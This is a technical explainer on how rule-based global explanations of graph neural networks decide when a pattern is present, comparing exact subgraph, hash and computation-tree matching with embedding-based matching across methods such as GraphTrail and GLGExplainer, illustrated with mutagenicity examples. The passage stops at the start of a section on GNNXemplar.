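# Exact structural matching and learned matching in rule-based explanations of graph neural networks

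## Graph neural networks, rules and the question of when a pattern is present

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that works on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Chemists use GNNs to screen molecules, and banks use them to detect fraud. A GNN computes a vector of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining that vector with information from the node's neighbours, then uses the resulting vectors to make a prediction. The vectors mean little to a human reader, so researchers have developed methods that translate a trained network into logical rules, such as "if the graph contains pattern A and not pattern B, the network predicts class 1". To apply such a rule to a new graph, one must decide when pattern A counts as present. One option is to accept only an exact copy of the pattern (structural matching). Another is to also accept a different part of the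 graph that the network's vectors place in the same group (learned matching). The choice can change what the rule predicts, and therefore how well it describes the network.

### From a molecule to a prediction

Nitromethane is a small molecule that can be represented as a graph. Without its hydrogen atoms, it has a carbon atom attached to a nitrogen atom, which is attached to two oxygen atoms, so the graph has four nodes and three edges. Each node has features, in this case its atom type written as three numbers: (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen. The graph's topology is its pattern of connections, regardless of atom type.

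In one round of message passing, every node collects its neighbours' vectors, merges them and updates its own vector with the result. A common version, which appears in the lecture slides of CAMML (2026), averages the neighbours:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u \; + \; B\,h_v\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $W$ and $B$ are weights that the network learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For simplicity, the example uses that function, a $W$ that halves its input and a $B$ that leaves its input unchanged. No number in the example is negative, so $\sigma$ has no effect.

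| Atom | Starting vector | Average of neighbours | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.17, 1, 0.33) |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 1) |

The vectors in the last column are the nodes' embeddings. The nitrogen's embedding now reflects both its own type and its surroundings, which are one part carbon to two parts oxygen. A second round would bring in information from atoms two steps away. After $L$ rounds, or layers, a node's embedding can depend only on the part of the graph within $L$ steps of it, which is called the node's receptive field. In a ring of six carbons, opposite atoms are three steps apart, so a network needs three layers for an atom's embedding to depend on the whole ring. Adding many more layers causes over-smoothing, in which all the embeddings drift towards the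 same value.

To classify the whole molecule, the network has to merge the node embeddings into one vector. Mean pooling averages them, which gives nitromethane the graph embedding (0.29, 0.625, 0.58). A final layer then computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In this example, the score for "mutagenic" (able to cause genetic mutations) is four times the nitrogen entry plus the oxygen entry, minus 0.8, and the score for "not mutagenic" is zero. Nitromethane therefore scores 2.28 for "mutagenic". With two classes and one score fixed at zero, softmax reduces to $e^s/(1+e^s)$, where $s$ is the other score, so the network gives a probability of 0.91 that the molecule is mutagenic.

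The network can give molecules with different shapes the same score and classify molecules with the same shape differently. Removing one oxygen from nitromethane gives nitrosomethane, which also scores exactly 2.28. Losing an oxygen lowers the oxygen entry, but averaging over fewer atoms raises the nitrogen entry, and with these weights the two changes cancel. Acetic acid has the same topology as nitromethane, with a carbon in place of the nitrogen, but its probability is only 0.45, so the network classifies it as not mutagenic.

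The invented weights were chosen to produce this effect, but trained networks show it too. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, started from random node features or random edges and adjusted them until a trained network's internal activations nearly matched those for a reference graph. The resulting graphs differed greatly from the reference for several standard kinds of GNN. Because an optimiser searched for these graphs, the experiment doesn't show how often different real molecules produce nearly the same activations.

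### Rules over predicates

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for instance by marking the atoms that mattered most in a molecule. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a global explanation as one that gives the conditions under which the network assigns any input to a particular class. Rule-based global explanations build these conditions by joining predicates with AND, OR and NOT. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of a node or a graph, such as "contains a nitro group".

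Rules are usually written in disjunctive normal form, an OR of clauses that each join conditions with AND. One class may need several clauses, as in the synthetic dataset BAMultiShapes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, made it by attaching small shapes (a house, a grid or a wheel) to random graphs. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three shapes, so the rule has one clause for each pair: (house AND grid AND NOT wheel) OR (house AND wheel AND NOT grid) OR (grid AND wheel AND NOT house). Each class has its own formula. Ideally, according to *GRAPHTRAIL* by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, whenever the network predicts a class, that class's formula is true and every other formula is false.

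That rule describes the dataset's labels. An explainer's rule is meant to describe the network's predictions, and a network trained on BAMultiShapes may have learned something else.

Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, illustrate the idea with a shorter rule: if a molecule contains a nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens) AND a six-carbon ring, it is mutagenic. They apply it to a molecule that has the ring but lacks the nitro group. The nitro predicate is false, which makes the whole condition false, so the rule does not classify the molecule as mutagenic.

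### One rule, two ways of matching

That evaluation rested on the assumption that everyone agrees on which molecules lack a nitro group. The table shows the probabilities that the network from the example above, with the same weights, gives for four molecules, each with one group attached to a six-carbon ring. Nitrobenzene has a nitro group, nitrosobenzene a nitroso group (nitrogen with one oxygen), aniline an amine group (nitrogen with no oxygen) and benzoic acid a carboxyl group (carbon with two oxygens).

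The table also shows two evaluations of Geng and colleagues' rule, one with exact matching and one with learned matching. Exact matching accepts only a nitrogen with two oxygens as a nitro group. Learned matching accepts any atom whose embedding has a nitrogen entry of at least 0.9, because the nitrogen in a nitro group has an entry of 1. Both methods identify the ring in the same way.

| Molecule | Network's probability of "mutagenic" | Network's class | Rule, exact matching | Rule, learned matching |
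|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | 0.60 | mutagenic | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| Nitrosobenzene | 0.55 | mutagenic | not mutagenic | mutagenic |
| Aniline | 0.47 | not mutagenic | not mutagenic | mutagenic |
| Benzoic acid | 0.37 | not mutagenic | not mutagenic | not mutagenic |

Exact matching fails on nitrosobenzene. The network puts this molecule in the same class as nitrobenzene, but the nitro predicate is false because an oxygen is missing. This is a missed match, in which the explanation leaves out a subgraph that the network treats like the pattern. Learned matching corrects this error but makes a false match on aniline, where it accepts a group that the network treats differently from nitro. "Treats alike" here means only that the predicted class is the same. Under a stricter standard, 0.60 and 0.55 would count as different.

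No threshold on the nitrogen entry can separate the amine from the other two nitrogen-bearing groups, because the entry is 1 for all three. A threshold on the oxygen entry could, since that entry is zero for the amine's nitrogen. Whether learned matching produces false matches therefore depends on which parts of the embedding the matching rule uses, and on how closely those parts correspond to the ones the final layer uses.

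Armgaan and colleagues made this kind of comparison experimentally in their *GRAPHTRAIL* paper. They took formulas from GLGExplainer, a method by Azzolin and colleagues that clusters explanatory subgraphs by their embeddings and learns rules over the clusters. In the original version, a concept is present if a subgraph from the input falls into the right cluster. They also tested a version that replaced each cluster with its most central subgraph and counted the concept as present only if the input contained that subgraph. With this change, the formulas' agreement with the network fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, and from 0.48 to zero on BAMultiShapes.

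The comparison shows that the formula alone does not determine the prediction, since the predictions changed while the formula stayed the same. It does not settle which way of matching is better. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the drop to clusters whose members vary so widely in structure that one example represents them badly. An exact match to a poor example will fail whether or not exact matching is a good method in general.

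Exact matching can be impractical in large networks with detailed node data. In a citation network, for example, a node's features may list hundreds of words. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues point out that the same subgraph with identical features then rarely occurs twice, and they call for approximate matching in embedding space instead.

### Agreement, faithfulness and new graphs

Researchers usually score a rule by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation's prediction agrees with the network's. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes this as accuracy computed with the network's predictions as the target instead of the true labels. (Geng and colleagues use a variant, data-grounded fidelity, computed on the final explanations shown to users.) In the table above, both versions of the rule have a fidelity of 75%, although one misses a match and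 the other accepts a false one.

"Fidelity" has another meaning in the literature on graph explanations. In *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024), for example, it involves running the network on the explanatory subgraph alone, or on the graph without it, and comparing the output with the original prediction. This tests a subgraph, whereas the fidelity of a rule set is a rate of agreement across many inputs.

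Fidelity is also separate from accuracy. *GRAPHTRAIL*, by Armgaan and colleagues, reports that eight chemical groups together identify 75% of the mutagens in the Mutagenicity dataset. These include aromatic amines, such as the one in aniline. A rule that flags aniline may be closer to the chemists' list than the network is, but it still misdescribes the network, because an explanation of the network has to reproduce its mistakes.

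A faithful explanation must describe what drives the network's output as well as agree with it. The example rule fails to do this because it lists the six-carbon ring as a requirement for "mutagenic", when in this network the ring counts against that class. The final layer gives the carbon entry a weight of zero, so the ring affects the score only by adding atoms to the average, which lowers the score. The network gives nitromethane, which has no ring, a 0.91 probability of being mutagenic, compared with 0.60 for nitrobenzene. Measuring fidelity on the four molecules cannot reveal the error because all four contain a ring.

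*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the general point that an explanation can give almost the same predictions as a black box while using completely different features. Its example is COMPAS, which scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, and the paper argues that ProPublica should not have concluded that COMPAS relied on the features that were important in that model.

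One way to check faithfulness is to change the input. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines faithfulness by two properties. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside it changes, and necessary if changes to the explanation itself alter the prediction. Shrinking the ring in nitrobenzene to a single carbon produces nitromethane, and the network still predicts "mutagenic", so the ring was not necessary, at least for this change. Some researchers doubt that explanations fitted after training can pass such tests at all. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, write that explainers that highlight important nodes or motifs "inherently lack faithfulness" because they only approximate the network. The ring example supports the weaker claim that a fitted rule can name the wrong cause without losing any fidelity,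 so its faithfulness needs separate evidence.

An explanation generalises if it still agrees with the network on graphs that were not used to build it. The example rule does not generalise to molecules without a ring. For nitromethane, exact and learned matching both give "not mutagenic", while the network predicts "mutagenic". This agreement is separate from the network's own accuracy on new graphs. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, report both figures for a simple GNN on Citeseer, a citation network. On the test nodes, the network was right 61.7% of the time, and their rules agreed with it 83.5% of the time.

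In an appendix to their ICLR 2026 paper on LogicXGNN, Geng and colleagues write that the method's way of evaluating predicates allows it to "identify functionally equivalent subgraphs by leveraging the GNN's learned representations". They say it therefore explains more accurately and generalises better than methods that rely on purely structural matching. The question is in what sense such subgraphs are equivalent, and whether recognising them accounts for the better results.

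## Matching by exact structure

"Purely structural matching" can refer to several different tests. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, it meant subgraph isomorphism, a search for a copy of the pattern inside the graph. Other methods compare short codes for each node's surroundings, or the trees of neighbours that a network combines. All of these tests require an exact match, but they can give different results for the same molecule.

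### Searching for a copy of the pattern

A graph contains a pattern if each node of the pattern can stand for a different node of the graph, with the same features and with every edge of the pattern in place. Formally, a pattern with edges $E_P$ occurs in a graph with edges $E_G$ if there is a mapping $f$ that never sends two pattern nodes to the same graph node and satisfies

$$x_u = x_{f(u)} \quad \text{and} \quad (u,v) \in E_P \Rightarrow (f(u), f(v)) \in E_G$$

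for all pattern nodes $u$ and $v$, where $x_u$ stands for the features of node $u$. In their GraphTrail paper, Armgaan and colleagues print the second condition the other way round. Taken literally, their version would find a triangle in any three unconnected nodes, so it is almost certainly a slip.

The usual way to look for such a mapping is VF2, an algorithm that Luigi Cordella and colleagues introduced in 2001. It builds the mapping one pair of nodes at a time. *Edge-wise Graph Alignments* (2026) describes the process as a search tree whose branches are partial mappings.

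Suppose the pattern is a nitro group and the graph is nitrobenzene. VF2 starts with an empty mapping and pairs the pattern's nitrogen with the molecule's nitrogen. It then searches that nitrogen's three neighbours for a match for the pattern's first oxygen. The ring carbon has the wrong type, but either oxygen matches. VF2 pairs the pattern's second oxygen with the remaining one, and the search succeeds.

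In nitrosobenzene, VF2 matches the pattern's first oxygen to the molecule's only oxygen, which leaves none for the second. VF2 then backtracks, undoing the latest pair and trying another. No other pair works for the oxygen, and the molecule has no other nitrogen, so the search ends without a match. With aniline, VF2 can stop earlier. Its look-ahead rules, which *Survey on Instruction Selection* (2013) describes, check that enough unused nodes remain for the rest of the pattern. The pattern's nitrogen has two neighbours and aniline's has only one, so VF2 rejects the first pair.

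Subgraph isomorphism is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. According to *Survey on Instruction Selection*, the VF2 algorithm takes on the order of $n! \cdot n$ steps in the worst case and polynomial time in the best case, and it has handled graphs with thousands of nodes. The manual for igraph, a widely used graph library, lists the time complexity as exponential.

Search time depends most on the size of the pattern. A three-atom pattern has at most 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 possible placements in a 30-atom molecule, which a computer can check almost instantly. A 15-atom pattern has about 2 × 10²⁰, so the search is practical only if it rejects nearly all of them early. Geng and colleagues used igraph's VF2, with a limit of ten minutes per instance, to evaluate the methods they compared with LogicXGNN. They left the few instances that reached the limit out of their results.

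### What counts as containing a pattern

The definition above allows the graph to have extra edges between the matched nodes, which is called non-induced matching. Induced matching forbids them, so nodes that are unconnected in the pattern must also be unconnected in the graph. Either kind can also compare node labels, such as atom types, or consider only the connections.

The table applies these choices to one pattern, a chain of six carbons. Hexane is such a chain, and cyclohexane is a ring of six carbons. Pentanol is a chain of five carbons with an oxygen at the end, and piperidine is a ring of five carbons and a nitrogen. Hydrogens are left out.

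| Molecule | Labelled, non-induced | Labelled, induced | Unlabelled, non-induced | Unlabelled, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexane | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyclohexane | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pentanol | no | no | yes | yes |
| Piperidine | no | no | yes | no |

A chain fits around the cyclohexane ring if the test ignores the bond that closes the ring, so only induced matching rejects that molecule. Each column is an exact test, but no two accept the same molecules. A rule that contains this predicate is therefore ambiguous until its author states which test applies.

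Knowing that software uses VF2 isn't enough to tell whether it looks for induced or non-induced matches. *Deep Analysis on Subgraph Isomorphism* (2020) notes that VF2 and its successor VF3 both use the induced definition and had to be modified to find non-induced matches. The Python library NetworkX also searches for induced matches by default, and its documentation page *VF2 Algorithm* calls non-induced matches "monomorphisms". The igraph version of VF2 searches for non-induced matches. In a forum thread titled *Incorrect/Inconsistent subgraph identification when using get_subisomorphisms_vf2?*, a user asked why igraph had found a square in a graph where NetworkX's definition would rule it out. The reply was that the square was a subgraph but not an induced one, and that igraph has a different function for induced matches. Geng and colleagues used igraph, so their matching was presumably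 non-induced.

Labels are easy to leave out by accident. NetworkX ignores them unless the user adds a check, and igraph compares them only if the user supplies a list of node "colours" for both graphs. Without atom types, a nitro group is three nodes in a row, a pattern found in every molecule with a six-carbon ring. The rule "nitro group AND six-carbon ring" would classify all four molecules from the earlier example as mutagenic, including benzoic acid, which has no nitrogen. Geng and colleagues name the igraph function they used but do not state whether they gave it atom types.

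### Comparing hashes

A Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) hash replaces the search with a comparison of two short codes. The procedure, which Boris Weisfeiler and Andrey Leman published in 1968, resembles message passing with labels in place of vectors. In the NetworkX version, each node's first label in an unlabelled graph is its degree, the number of neighbours it has. In each round, the program joins each node's label with its neighbours' sorted labels and turns the resulting string into a new label. At the end, it counts how often each label occurred and converts the counts into one code for the whole graph.

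Nitroethane is a small example. Without hydrogens, it is a chain of two carbons and a nitrogen, with two oxygens bonded to the nitrogen. The letters in the last column stand in for the long strings the program would produce.

| Atom | Starting label | Own label, then neighbours' labels | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 1 | 1, then 2 | A |
| Middle carbon | 2 | 2, then 1, 3 | B |
| Nitrogen | 3 | 3, then 1, 1, 2 | C |
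| Each oxygen | 1 | 1, then 3 | D |

When labels start as degrees, the end carbon and the two oxygens in nitroethane have the same label. One round separates the carbon from the oxygens because their neighbours differ. A second round doesn't separate the oxygens because their surroundings are identical. The final label counts are one A, one B, one C and two Ds. Propanoic acid has the same topology, with a carbon in place of the nitrogen, so it gets the same hash. If the labels start as atom types instead, the two molecules get different hashes.

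Hashing is fast because each round only has to go through the edges. Geng and colleagues estimate that hashing one receptive field in an $L$-layer network takes about $L(\nu + \varepsilon)$ steps, where $\nu$ and $\varepsilon$ are the numbers of nodes and edges in the field. They hash receptive fields without node features. The hashes also depend on the software. Before version 3.5, NetworkX mistakenly ran one extra round on undirected graphs without labels, so a hash from an older version may not match the hash of the same graph today.

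Unlike subgraph isomorphism, hashing compares whole graphs and does not show whether one contains the other. To find a local pattern with hashing, a program hashes the neighbourhood of every node and compares each hash with the pattern's. Any extra atom in the neighbourhood changes the hash. Within two steps of the nitrogen, and including the nitrogen itself, nitromethane has four non-hydrogen atoms, nitroethane has five and nitrobenzene has six. Their neighbourhoods therefore have different hashes, although VF2 would find the same nitro group in all three.

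Hashing can also fail by giving different graphs the same code. For example, suppose one graph has a hub joined to six nodes that form a ring, and another has a hub joined to six nodes that form two separate triangles. In both graphs, the hub has degree 6 and every other node has degree 3. After one round, the hub's string in both graphs is "6, then 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3" and every other node's string is "3, then 3, 3, 6". Nodes that shared a label still share one, so the two hashes are equal however many rounds are run.

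The two graphs are different, since removing the hub leaves one ring in the first and two disconnected triangles in the second. A subgraph search would also find four nodes that are all connected to each other in the second graph but not in the first. In a social network, the first hub could be a person whose six contacts form a single circle, and the second could be someone who belongs to two separate groups of friends.

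NetworkX's documentation refers to "strong guarantees" that different graphs will get different hashes, and Geng and colleagues describe the hash as a unique identifier for each receptive-field topology. The two hub graphs are an exception to both claims because they share a hash. Each is a possible receptive field for a one-layer network, since every node is within one step of the hub. The collision does not necessarily make an explanation wrong, because a standard GNN may also be unable to tell the two graphs apart.

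### Comparing computation trees

A computation tree shows what a network combines to produce one node's embedding. The node is the root, its neighbours are the next level, their neighbours are the level below, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. Nodes can appear more than once because messages travel both ways along each edge. For the nitrogen in nitromethane, the two-layer tree is N(C(N), O(N), O(N)), because the nitrogen has three neighbours and each has the nitrogen as its only neighbour.

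To compare two trees, a program sorts the branches at every level and writes the result as a string. Two trees are the same exactly when their strings are the same. Armgaan and colleagues point out that this takes time proportional to the number of edges in the tree, whereas comparing general graphs takes exponential time in the worst case. But the trees can be much larger than the graphs they come from. For the seven-node graph with a hub and a ring, the hub's three-layer tree has 97 nodes.

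Different neighbourhoods can have the same tree, as with the two hub graphs, but comparing trees is not equivalent to comparing hashes. Suppose a third hub has six neighbours with no connections to each other. With one layer and no labels, its tree is a root with six branches, the same as for the other two hubs, because a one-layer tree leaves out edges between neighbours. The neighbourhood's hash includes those edges, so it differs from the hashes of the other two. Neighbourhoods with the same hash can also have different trees. In propane, a chain of three carbons, all three atoms lie within two steps of both the end carbon and the middle one, so the two neighbourhoods have the same hash. Their trees differ because each tree is rooted at its own central atom, while an ordinary graph hash doesn't record which node is at the centre.

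### GraphTrail: rules over computation trees

GraphTrail (Armgaan et al., NeurIPS 2024) builds its rules from exact matches between computation trees. Given a trained network and a set of graphs, it first lists the computation tree of every node, including node features, and removes duplicates. This keeps the number of candidate patterns manageable, since a 30-atom molecule has over a billion subsets of atoms but only 30 computation trees. The whole Mutagenicity dataset has about 131,000 trees before deduplication.

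GraphTrail then scores each tree by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much one player contributes to a team. Here the players are trees, and the score of a team $S$ is

$$V(S) = \sum_{G} \log p_S(\text{true class of } G)$$

where $p_S$ is the network's probability when it pools only the nodes whose trees belong to $S$. The Shapley value of tree $i$ is its average effect on this score, over all the teams it could join:

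$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|C|-|S|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\big(V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big)$$

$C$ is the set of all distinct trees. Suppose there are only two, and the score is −0.7 with neither tree, −0.3 with only the first, −0.6 with only the second and −0.1 with both. Adding the first tree raises the score by 0.4 if the second is absent and by 0.5 if it is present, so the first tree's value is the average, 0.45. Adding the second tree raises the score by 0.1 if the first is absent and by 0.2 if it is present, so the second tree's value is 0.15.

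Thousands of trees form too many teams to evaluate, so GraphTrail samples the teams. It also saves time by computing one embedding for each distinct tree and reusing it, which works because nodes with equal trees have equal embeddings. $V$ uses the true class rather than the class the network predicts, so the scores favour trees that help the network predict correctly. A tree that mainly causes mistakes may therefore never reach the rules, even though an explanation of the network should include it.

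The trees with the highest values become the predicates. GraphTrail combines them into one formula per class by symbolic regression, a search over formulas built with AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR (true when exactly one of two conditions holds). The search starts with several populations of random formulas. It repeatedly picks the best formula from a group, either changes it at random or swaps parts between two good formulas, and discards the oldest. It selects the formula with the fewest disagreements with the network after adding a penalty for length. Armgaan and colleagues found that fidelity stopped improving on most datasets at around 50 trees.

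To apply a formula to a new graph, GraphTrail computes the tree of every node. A predicate is true if at least one node's tree exactly matches the predicate's tree, and the number of matching nodes has no effect. For the three-layer networks in the paper, the whole tree must match to a depth of three steps, which is a much stricter condition than having a nitro group somewhere in the molecule.

The table gives the fidelity that Armgaan and colleagues reported on held-out graphs, averaged over three runs. MUTAG and NCI1 are two more sets of molecules. The last column gives the fidelity when they chose trees at random instead of by Shapley value.

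| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | GraphTrail, random trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| MUTAG | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| NCI1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The drop with random trees shows that the choice of patterns accounts for much of the result. The lead over GLGExplainer is less certain on MUTAG, where the test set had only about 38 of the 188 molecules and scores varied by 0.09 to 0.10 between runs. The GLGExplainer scores also come from reruns by Armgaan and colleagues, who got lower results than Azzolin and colleagues had published and suspect that test data leaked into the original Mutagenicity experiment.

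Another of their results shows that a high score can mean little. On BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail reached a fidelity of 1.00 for a type of network called GAT, but the network itself was right only half the time. This suggests the network gave nearly every graph the same class, in which case a formula that always predicts that class would match it almost perfectly.

The formula for Mutagenicity looked more informative. Armgaan and colleagues count six of the eight known toxic groups in it, including aromatic nitro and aromatic amine, but two of the six appear only as fragments that could be extended into the full group.

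All these scores describe formulas over trees, which are hard to read, so GraphTrail displays each tree as the neighbourhood that most often produces it. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that a different neighbourhood with the same trees could be substituted without changing the fidelity. The displayed neighbourhood is therefore only one of the structures that could satisfy the exact match. Geng and colleagues later scored the displayed subgraphs themselves and found that some were chemically impossible.

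### The case for exact matching

A reader can check an exact match by hand. If a program reports that a molecule contains a nitro group, it can list which atom matches each atom in the pattern, and a chemist needs only to confirm three atom types and two bonds. This check is quick even when finding the match takes a long search, and it does not require access to the neural network or trust in its embeddings. Rules that contain NOT are harder to check because no short list of atoms can prove that a pattern is absent, so the reader has to repeat the search or trust the program that ran it.

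Chemists already match exact structures using SMARTS, a pattern language that extends SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The pattern `[N+](=O)[O-]` matches a nitrogen with one double-bonded oxygen and one single-bonded, negatively charged oxygen. Putting a lower-case `c` in front restricts the pattern to groups attached to an aromatic carbon. SMARTS can also express alternatives, such as `[N,O]` for "nitrogen or oxygen". Exact matching can therefore accept variation, as long as the author specifies which variations are allowed. However, some databases draw the nitro group with two double bonds and no charges, and the pattern above misses those entries unless the software standardises them first.

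Software that simulates chemical reactions also uses exact matching. *The Graph Grammar Library* (2013) describes a system in which each chemical rule has a left side, which is the pattern to find, and a right side, which replaces it. The system finds the left side with the VF2 algorithm and lets users add further constraints on the match. The match has to be exact because a loose one could make the program rewrite the wrong atoms.

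*GDLNN* (2025) builds the patterns into the classifier. Each input to its neural network corresponds to a graph pattern, so finding the most important inputs also finds the patterns behind a prediction. To show these patterns in a particular graph, the method removes nodes as long as the graph still satisfies the important patterns, then displays what is left.

### Where exact matching breaks down

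Checking for a small, known pattern is usually fast, but deciding which patterns to look for is much harder because the number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph. In their later GNNXemplar paper, Armgaan and colleagues say this search takes too much computation to be practical on large graphs. GraphTrail avoids the search by considering only computation trees, but it failed to finish within 12 hours on three large social-network datasets when Geng and colleagues tested it. They attribute its slowness to how many times it has to run the network, so the timeouts are not evidence against exact matching itself.

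It is also unclear what "identical" should mean for continuous features. If each atom has a measured charge, an exact test treats 0.412 and 0.413 as different labels and rejects the match. The NetworkX hash has the same problem because it converts each value into text before comparing. Rounding helps, but two similar values can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

The library's VF2 functions can match numbers that differ by no more than a set tolerance, but the matches then no longer form consistent groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, a charge of 0.44 matches both 0.40 and 0.48, but those two do not match each other. The set of atoms that share a pattern therefore depends on which atom served as the example. Leaving the features out makes the groups consistent again but ignores information that the network may use.

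Even with discrete labels, large patterns rarely repeat. Mutagenicity has 14 node types. A node with three neighbours could have any of 14 types, and its neighbours could form 560 combinations of types, which makes 7,840 possible one-step patterns. Chemistry rules out most of them, but each further step multiplies the possibilities. In large networks, as Armgaan and colleagues note, a node's two-step neighbourhood can include thousands of other nodes. A predicate that requires an exact copy of such a neighbourhood may be true only for the node it came from, so a rule built on it would be useless for new graphs.

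## Matching by the network's learned representations

Exact matching works poorly when features are continuous or large patterns rarely repeat. Learned matching avoids both problems by comparing embeddings, which can be close without being identical. But a predicate has to be true or false, so the method's designer must decide which embeddings to compare, how close is close enough, and what to show the reader. Five published methods make these decisions differently. Four use embeddings from the network being explained, while GLGExplainer trains a separate network to produce them.

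### Grouping nodes by their embeddings

The simplest approach is to cluster nodes by their embeddings. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) takes node embeddings from a trained network's last message-passing layer and groups them with k-means, which divides points into $k$ clusters so that each point is in the cluster with the nearest centre. Each cluster is a concept, and a new node has the concept whose centre is nearest to its embedding. For each concept, the user sees the neighbourhoods of the five nodes closest to the centre. The user chooses $k$ and how far the neighbourhoods extend.

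*TREEX* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses each node's last-layer embedding as a stand-in for its computation tree. It runs k-means within each graph and keeps the edges that the most trees in a cluster share. It then clusters the resulting subgraphs across the whole dataset and represents each final cluster by the subgraph nearest its centre. TreeX also uses some structural matching, because it merges two clusters if a WL test finds that they have the same representative. The user sees subgraphs with positive or negative weights for each class instead of a logical rule. For Mutagenicity, the subgraphs that count towards "mutagenic" include the nitro and amine groups.

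TreeX fits these weights so that the network's own classifier, given the weighted concepts, predicts a chosen class. With the fitted weights, the classifier reproduced the network's prediction for 93% to 100% of the test graphs that the network had classified correctly, depending on the dataset and class. But when Lu and colleagues applied the true-class weights to graphs that the network had misclassified, the classifier predicted the true class for 74% to 100% of them. The weights seem to push the classifier towards whichever class they were fitted for, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the concepts describe what the network uses.

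*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) presents INSIDE-GNN, which records only whether each entry of a node's embedding is active, meaning above zero, and uses no distances. An activation rule lists some entries and a class, and a graph matches if at least one node has all the listed entries active. In the example network from the first section, the rule "nitrogen and oxygen entries active, so mutagenic" matches nitrobenzene and nitrosobenzene but not aniline or benzoic acid, so it agrees with the network on all four. However, the rule treats an entry of 0.01 the same as an entry of 5. The search for rules favours combinations of entries that are unusually active given the rules already found, and it penalises long rules. Since the entries mean little to a reader, the last step describes the matching nodes by graph properties or common subgraphs.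 This adds a second approximation, because a node can fit the description without activating the rule.

### GLGExplainer: prototypes of local explanations

GLGExplainer clusters pieces of graphs instead of nodes. Azzolin and colleagues first run PGExplainer, an existing local explainer that scores how important each edge was to a prediction. They then remove the low-scoring edges, which usually leaves separate pieces, such as a house and a grid. For BAMultiShapes, they sort the scores from high to low and cut at the first score that differs from the previous one by at least 40%. If PGExplainer misses a piece that mattered, GLGExplainer can't recover it.

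A second GNN, trained for this purpose, turns each piece into a vector $e$ of ten numbers. Training also places $m$ prototypes, which are points $p_1, \dots, p_m$ in the same ten-dimensional space. The share of a piece that belongs to prototype $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{r_i}{r_1 + \dots + r_m}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Azzolin and colleagues write this as a softmax of logarithms, which is equivalent. Suppose the squared distance from a piece to one prototype is 0.1 and to another is 2. The ratios are about 11 and 1.5, so the shares are 0.88 and 0.12.

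GLGExplainer then assigns the whole piece to the prototype with the largest share. There is no cutoff, so a piece at squared distances of 100 and 101 from two prototypes is still assigned to the first, even though it resembles neither. Without this all-or-nothing assignment, the fidelity of the formulas fell by more than half.

A concept is true for a graph if at least one of the graph's pieces belongs to that concept's cluster. A small logic network learns to predict the explained network's output class from the list of true concepts. GLGExplainer then uses the logic network's truth table to write a formula for each class. It turns each combination of concepts that leads to the class into a clause and joins the clauses with OR.

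The second GNN, the prototypes and the logic network train together. The training objective rewards agreement with the explained network's predictions and closeness between prototypes and pieces, but not structural similarity. On BAMultiShapes, one cluster, which Azzolin and colleagues call "Mix", contained pieces with at least two shapes. The network put nearly all graphs with two or three shapes in class 1, so the cluster is useful for prediction, but it doesn't correspond to any one shape.

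The user sees the formula with each concept drawn as the piece that has the largest share in its prototype. The formula was fitted to whole clusters, but the user sees only one member of each. Armgaan and colleagues exposed this gap in their GraphTrail paper by replacing each cluster with a single subgraph. Data-grounded fidelity evaluates the displayed subgraphs because of this gap.

In the original experiments, GLGExplainer reached a test fidelity of 0.96 on BAMultiShapes and 0.81 on Mutagenicity, although the later reruns gave lower figures. Its learned matching also correctly captured a mistake by the network. A BAMultiShapes graph with all three shapes belongs to class 0, but the network misclassified every such graph in the training set, and GLGExplainer's formula likewise put the combination in class 1.

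### GNNXemplar: rules built around typical nodes

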